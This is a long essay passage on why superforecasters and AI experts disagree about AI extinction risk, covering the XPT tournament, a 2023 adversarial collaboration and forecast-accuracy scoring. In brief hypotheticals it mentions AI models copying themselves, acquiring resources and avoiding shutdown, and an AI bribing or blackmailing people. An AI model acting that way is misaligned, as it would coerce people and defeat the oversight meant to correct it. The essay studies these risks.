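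## Why did forecasters and domain experts fail to convince each other?

Alexander and Pinker had little reason to change their minds in public. In 2022 researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which gave people a reason to do so by paying them for accuracy and for persuading each other. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, all either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates, but they didn't converge.

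### Paying people to predict each other

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then moved into mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's work. They could revise their estimates along the way.

An ordinary tournament pays forecasters once the result is known, which isn't possible for forecasts about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes also scoring how well people predict one another's judgements. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had already developed a method for this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers recruit people with good track records, split them into two independent groups, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so they can calculate payments without knowing the true risk. If that median is 3%, a forecast of 4% misses by one point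 and a forecast of 8% misses by five. If the penalty is based on the squared distance, it is 25 times as large for the second forecast as for the first.

The danger is that everyone may settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does serious modelling, and they expect it to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

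In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters paid by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid according to what happened, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it finds the truth about AI extinction, where serious work doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. The method also rewards people for copying a bias they expect others to have. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that nobody would expect a bias from forecasters with strong records, but part of the two groups' dispute is whether those records carry over to AI extinction.

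The XPT gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Careful forecasters may be less worried, or people with typical views may find it easier to guess what is typical, in which case the result is not evidence about the risk.

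### Where the two groups ended up

In the first two rows of the table, the experts are the AI experts. In the other two, they are the domain experts generally.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any cause kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

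The AI experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and their figure for catastrophe is nearly six times as high. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that superforecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone at 18%, and the experts at 25%. (These percentages are rough, because a ratio of two medians needn't match what any one person believes.) So the groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether anyone would survive one.

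Estimates also varied widely within the groups. One participant later wrote that they had put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, while at least two of the experts put it below 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of neural networks can't explain that pattern, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

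Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

### Why rational people shouldn't agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes this result look strange. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule as they learn different things. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They don't have to exchange their evidence, because each can learn from the other's estimate.

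For example, suppose Maya and Leo both start by giving some event a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Maya finds evidence that is four times as likely if the event is coming, which takes her to odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. Leo independently finds evidence that is half as likely if the event is coming, which takes him to 1 to 18, or 5%. When Leo announces his 5%, Maya knows that he started at 10%, so she can work out how strong his evidence was. He can do the same with her 31%. They both then combine the two pieces of evidence:

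1/9 × 4 × 1/2 = 2/9, or a probability of 18%

If XPT participants had been like Maya and Leo, seeing each other's estimates would have been enough to make them agree, without any persuasive arguments. But the theorem assumes that both people had the same probabilities before they saw any evidence, that both update perfectly, and that each knows this about the other. Without the shared starting point, people can exchange all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose Maya instead starts at 25% and Leo at 0.1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Maya goes to 77% and Leo to 1%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

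Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think the failure to converge is less puzzling if participants sought evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated others' long-run forecasts.

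The second finding does suggest a bias, because people often assume that others think as they do. The first is more ambiguous, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would forecast fairly ordinary years followed by a disaster, even if they were unbiased. Forecasters who give 0.1% for the year 2100 also run no more risk of embarrassment than those who give 50%.

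### Eight more weeks of argument

Some readers thought participants in the XPT hadn't had a fair chance to persuade each other. Participants had to divide their time among 59 questions, and several later complained of hasty notes, slow replies and anonymous teammates. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions weren't enough to absorb them.

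In April and May 2023 the institute therefore tried again with fewer people and only one subject. Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change their minds. They chose eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had taken part in the XPT, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

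The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a private forum, and took part in about 35 moderated one-hour calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than usual because it excludes a future in which AI permanently rules a large and prosperous population.

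The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, released that March. Only one cited something like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

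Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. Concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for expecting it is mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain the opposing arguments that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to give it the right aims, and that competition would make companies careless. People can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but each side clearly knew the other's main arguments.

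### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They turned the best ones into forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the medians. For comparison, the sceptics' starting estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

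| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: new estimate | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
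| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

The question about evaluators was the best at bringing the sides together, but its effect was small. Take two participants who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap will grow to 30.3 points, because Yael's estimate will rise far more than Blake's. If they don't, it will shrink to 19.2. Combining the two participants' forecasts gives the discovery a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

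0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Learning the answer in 2030 would therefore be expected to reduce the disagreement by only about one point. (Rosenberg and colleagues' figure is 21.5.) Most of the reduction would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing alarming turned up.

Some of this weakness follows from the laws of probability. Your current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If both sides expected the same answer to some question, and that answer would bring their estimates together, they would already have moved closer.

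Oddly, the last row of the table shows that the concerned group would become less worried after two deadly AI disasters, possibly because disasters would push governments to act. But on a quicker version of the question, which took about ten minutes instead of an hour, the same group's median rose to 37%. Since the estimates moved in opposite directions depending on the version, they aren't a reliable guide to how people will react to real events.

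Some popular topics hardly mattered to either side. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year or if the government made companies test AI before release. They would have barely changed it if AI solved new mathematical problems, so the mathematical successes of 2026 have probably done little to reduce disagreement between such people.

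Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but most sceptics wouldn't change their estimates. This may be sensible, since you learn more when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind. It also means that the eleven people on each side don't provide eleven independent opinions, and that each camp could keep reassuring itself for a long time.

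### Different centuries and different defaults

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450.

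The sceptics expected this long delay partly because they thought people would still be needed for some important tasks that were hard to automate, as drivers had been with self-driving cars. They also expected robotics to lag behind reasoning and businesses to adopt new tools slowly. Concerned participants replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing its physical work, and that AI as capable as people would speed up AI research.

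At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

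Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The totals for the whole period are close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the dispute is about timing. That is partly right, but the agreement on totals may be shallow, because a forecast for the year 3023 has even less to support it than one for 2100, and a forecaster can answer 30% to mean "I have no idea". The groups were still very far apart on extinction itself, especially on what AI would do on its own. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics, a factor of 600. For people using AI to cause it, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17.

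The groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they applied this to different claims. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a few decades, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something much smarter than itself. One concerned participant observed that sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for people to die out and multiply the probabilities, which makes survival the default. Concerned participants were more likely to list everything that must go right for people to survive.

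Maya and Leo are in this situation when they start from 25% and 0.1%, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to it. Neither humanity's long survival nor the extinctions that followed its arrival settle which default is correct. Each side needs an argument for its own default, and the other side's failure to refute that default doesn't support it.

The participants disagreed about what some evidence would mean. When the organisers asked about world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten people thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others took it as a sign that very capable AI had arrived. Each view had supporters in both camps.

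### Which explanations hold up

The simplest explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates while experts reason about mechanisms. The 2023 discussions fit this quite well. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of danger, while concerned participants were more willing to act on theory. This explains why the same arguments affected the two groups differently, but it doesn't show which approach works better for AI.

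Another explanation is that the XPT attracted experts who were already worried. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could well have raised the experts' forecasts. But the AI experts' 3% doesn't look unusually high next to the 5% median in AI Impacts' much broader survey, though that survey also counted permanent disempowerment. Selection also can't explain why discussion didn't change either side's mind.

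The superforecasters may have known too little about AI, though the evidence for this is mixed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, found that many others saw recent progress as the latest round of hype. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts said 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups have been about equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved so far.

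The adversarial collaboration is better evidence against this explanation, since its sceptics read a great deal, expected very capable AI this century, and still put the risk at 0.12% at the end. But the organisers had picked sceptics whose estimates were still low after months of debate in the XPT, so these people were probably harder to persuade than most. They selected the concerned group in a similar way. The experiment shows that committed people rarely change each other's minds in eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence of how a newcomer would respond to the same arguments.

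Personality may matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The participants didn't take a personality test, so this is speculation.

The XPT's reading list may have influenced the answers. Its material on AI included seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. People often stay close to a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one, which psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring pulled the experts towards 5%, their 3% partly reflects those earlier forecasts. But the superforecasters had the same list and ended up below 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected them much less. It could also have lowered some answers. One participant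 suspected that people treated an earlier estimate of 10% as the most extreme respectable position and didn't want to go above it.

The format of the question may matter more than the list, since rare-event odds and "1 in X" answers lowered college graduates' estimates so much. Researchers on the XPT have said they expect a smaller effect among its participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the risks. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect on the graduates would change an estimate by a factor of thousands. Researchers could easily test for the effect by giving each format to half of a new group of experts and superforecasters.

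Very small probabilities are hard to state in any format, because nobody gets enough practice with them to learn the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. At the start of the 2023 project, the sceptics' estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a factor of 30 million, while the concerned group's ranged from 4% to 65%. The sceptics seem to have shared a judgement that catastrophe was unlikely and each turned it into a number in their own way.

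The two sides also disagreed less about what to do than their estimates suggest. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

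## Can past accuracy show whose estimate to trust?

Discussion didn't settle the disagreement in the XPT, but the participants had also answered questions with early deadlines. If one group had done much better on those, Ruth would have a reason to prefer its estimate of extinction risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (counting each part of the 59 original questions separately), and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

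### The first 38 results

Four of the results came from tests of AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
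| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Ruth can weigh this evidence by comparing the probabilities the two groups gave. The Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results were independent. They all depended on how quickly language models improved, so the evidence is much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

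The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect experts' general optimism about their own fields rather than better understanding.

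Over all 38 questions, the groups did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Narayanan and Kapoor distrusted all the XPT's extinction estimates, but wrote in 2024 that anyone who did give them weight should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that trained forecasters beat domain experts. The XPT results count against that opinion, because the trained forecasters did not beat the domain experts in this tournament.

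Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast did better than individuals by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the rule that the trend would continue. A rule that predicts no change will score well in most years but will never predict a catastrophe, so its success here doesn't make it a good guide to extinction risk.

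The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave different estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions, several of them correlated, measure a person's skill poorly. But it undermines a common reason for citing superforecasters, that better forecasters worry less. The XPT participants who worried less were the ones who best predicted other people's forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting events.

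More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and Ruth will learn almost nothing from it.

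### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 30% or lower, and another quarter gave 81% or higher.

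AI had solved or helped to solve two of the problems by the end of November 2026. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

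Many of the doubters on the panel had relied on the outside view, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years and that some of the others had been open for more than a century. Others thought that current AI could apply known techniques but couldn't produce the new concepts needed. Panelists with high estimates tended to cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was wrong about who would solve it first, but his timing was off by only a couple of months.

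It is harder than it looks to say how wrong the median forecast was, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* resolves the question as "No" unless the Clay Institute reports a solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took more than seven to recognise the one earlier solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave a 2% chance for 2027 almost entirely because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. So the panel's 10% for 2027 may well prove a good forecast of the Clay Institute's announcements, although it would have been a poor forecast of AI's abilities.

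The rule hardly affects the 60% for 2040, so that is the best figure to judge. The median expert thought the event more likely than not within fifteen years, and it happened within about one year. This doesn't refute the forecast, since events given 60% should happen more often than not. But people who expected AI to succeed so quickly would have given much more than 20% for 2030, even allowing for the Clay Institute's delays. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, almost the same as the experts' 20.4%, so the result can't help Ruth choose between the two groups.

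LEAP's more recent forecasts of AI progress may also prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would take. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

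The same survey covered AGI, defined as an affordable system that beats nine in ten professionals at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition. An expert who gave the median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

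Superforecasters therefore no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. They also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Since 2025, they have raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts have. Not all of these superforecasters took part in the XPT, but a reader who discounts superforecasters because they underrated AI in 2022 should know that their views have since changed.

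### From capability to extinction

All these results concern what AI can do, so they bear mainly on Ines's first premise, that AI will surpass people at planning. If she raises the probability of that premise from 80% to 95% because of the events of 2026, her estimate of extinction risk rises from 5% to 5.9%.

Being wrong about the date of an Olympiad medal matters even less for someone whose low estimate of extinction risk rests on the later steps of the argument. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's six premises already gave an 80% chance that dangerous systems would be possible by 2070. Raising that to 100% would increase the product of their answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration likewise thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

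Faster progress can still raise the risk indirectly by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. LEAP's median expert gave mass death from AI by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who used these figures, and treated rapid and slow progress as the only possibilities, would raise their estimate of the risk from 4% to 6% if they raised their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50%. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the disagreements in the XPT.

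Ruth might also wonder whether people who misjudged capability did so because of a habit that affects their other forecasts. For example, a forecaster who distrusts any argument about mechanisms until somebody demonstrates the result would have underrated AI's progress, and might be underrating its dangers for the same reason. That is possible, but the climate results show that the same distrust can lead to better forecasts. The best way to find out would be to score forecasts of harm.

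### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even a long record of scored forecasts would show whose estimate to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider one forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. The first might have the better record and still vastly overestimate the risk of extinction, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises forecasters for exaggerating very small probabilities.

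Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's overestimates.

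A footnote derives these figures from a rough argument about how the numbers scale. The full calculation for the logarithmic score goes as follows. G's habit matters only for the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%. It costs G an average of 0.0025 on those, which comes to 0.000025 per question overall. Luck matters far more, since the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.5. After each forecaster has answered *N* questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/*N*). For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected gap has to be 1.645 times as large as that:

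*N* = 2 × (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.000025)² ≈ 2 billion

The Brier score gives about 2 trillion. So the footnote is roughly right for the Brier score but too low by a factor of about 20 for the logarithmic score.

But these enormous figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so one may have better luck than the other. In a tournament like the XPT, people answer the same questions. F and G would give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both scores equally.

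| Questions needed for F to have a 95% chance of the better score | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, full calculation | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Only one question in a hundred reveals anything about G's habit, so the last row shows what happens if an organiser who wants to expose it asks only about very unlikely events. The selection would be imperfect because nobody knows the true probabilities in advance, but it would reduce an impossible number of questions to a number that a large forecasting project could manage.

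An even simpler test needs only one forecaster. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If G's probabilities were right, the chance of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That would be a good reason to suspect that they are too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the logarithmic score is extremely sensitive to underestimates, so they think an unsure forecaster has an incentive to choose the higher end of their range. But the penalty for an underestimate is large only if the rare event happens, and it usually doesn't. If a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to each of 100 independent events that actually have a one in a thousand chance, there is a 90% chance that none of them occurs and the forecaster looks perfect. A short record can therefore hide large underestimates as easily as overestimates.

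### Finding enough rare events

Forecasts on a few hundred questions could provide some evidence about the actual dispute. The AI experts in the XPT put the risk of extinction at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Suppose they differ by the same factor on lesser AI disasters, so that the experts give each of 100 independent events a 3% chance and the superforecasters give each 0.38%. If none of the events happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1, because their forecasts imply a 68% chance of that outcome and the experts' forecasts imply 4.8%. Two or three disasters would favour the experts instead.

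Nobody seems to have assembled such a set for AI. The XPT has only 38 resolved questions, and although many were about unlikely events, most weren't about AI. Even if every question had been about an event with a 1% chance of happening, there would have been a 68% chance that none happened, so that result would not be surprising. The project Harford describes, which asks AI forecasters about smaller AI-caused disasters, is closer to what this test requires.

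The main obstacle is finding enough independent questions. An organiser could easily write 300 questions by asking whether AI will cause a disaster in each of 30 countries in each of 10 years, but companies sell the same few models worldwide, so a dangerous fault in one could cause disasters in many countries at once. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the answers would make 300 questions equivalent to only about 19 independent ones, by the same formula that makes a large survey equivalent to a few independent opinions. Passing such a test would mean little, because if 19 independent events each have a 1% chance, usually none of them will happen.

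AI forecasters could help with the other half of the work, answering the questions. LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives medians of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had already reached parity on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much this means. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard by August had clearly beaten that price, so anyone could have matched the best of them by copying it. AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, but disasters would still be rare, and we would still have to wait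 for the results.

If a forecaster eventually passed all these tests, Ruth would know that this person doesn't exaggerate small risks in general, but she would still have to assume that their skill carries over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the announcement because of that record. The comparison is a little harsh, because a record on AI disasters would be much more relevant to AI extinction than elections are to aliens. Such a record would help most in judging how often an AI failure kills many people, and least in judging whether an AI system could defeat an organised human response, which none of the smaller disasters would have tested.

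### Forecasts over decades

Extinction forecasts usually run to 2100, but almost all the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a few years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) is an exception. It examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders.

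This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, and it is evidence that knowledge of a subject sometimes helps. But the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, and there were many countries to compare. A specialist on nuclear weapons could study which governments had laboratories, enemies and money, and how earlier governments in that position had behaved. AI is changing quickly, and there are no earlier cases of its arrival to study.

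The history of predictions about AI is mostly useful as a warning. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A prediction of when human-level AI will arrive can come true only when it arrives, so until then every prediction whose date has passed will have failed. That was the case for all the predictions dated before 2012 in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 collection of 95, which is sometimes cited to show that such forecasts always fail. These failures show that some people were too optimistic, but not that later predictions will fail too.

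The errors also go in different directions. Simon expected machines to catch up with people far too early, while the XPT's participants and the LEAP panel expected progress in mathematics to come too late. Someone who had corrected for Simon's mistake by adding a few decades to every forecast would have done especially badly in 2025 and 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence about who will predict later milestones well. Ruth can already learn something about that narrower question from past accuracy, and she will soon be able to learn much more.

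### Judging one person's record

People who worry about extinction often defer to particular thinkers rather than groups. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that many of them were giving too much weight to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently written as if catastrophe were nearly certain. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record of dramatic forecasts was mixed at best. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also argued, more tentatively, that Yudkowsky, in his debates with Hanson, had been too confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly in the hands of a small group.

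Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the clearest of these mistakes and had long since disowned them. They also objected that Garfinkel had searched for failures and left out successes, the main one being that Yudkowsky took the dangers of AI seriously many years before most researchers did. Garfinkel had already acknowledged that his examples were selective and that Yudkowsky deserved credit for seeing the problem early.

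Yudkowsky's early forecasts are weak evidence about how well he reasons now, but they are relevant to how much weight his confidence deserves, because he was also very sure of himself then. They are not evidence against his arguments, which other people can assess without trusting him. Raising the concern early doesn't show that he was right, since people now share it partly because he persuaded them. Critics of deference should apply the same standard to people who offer reassurance. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems. Hassabis proved more accurate, even though he had a company to promote.

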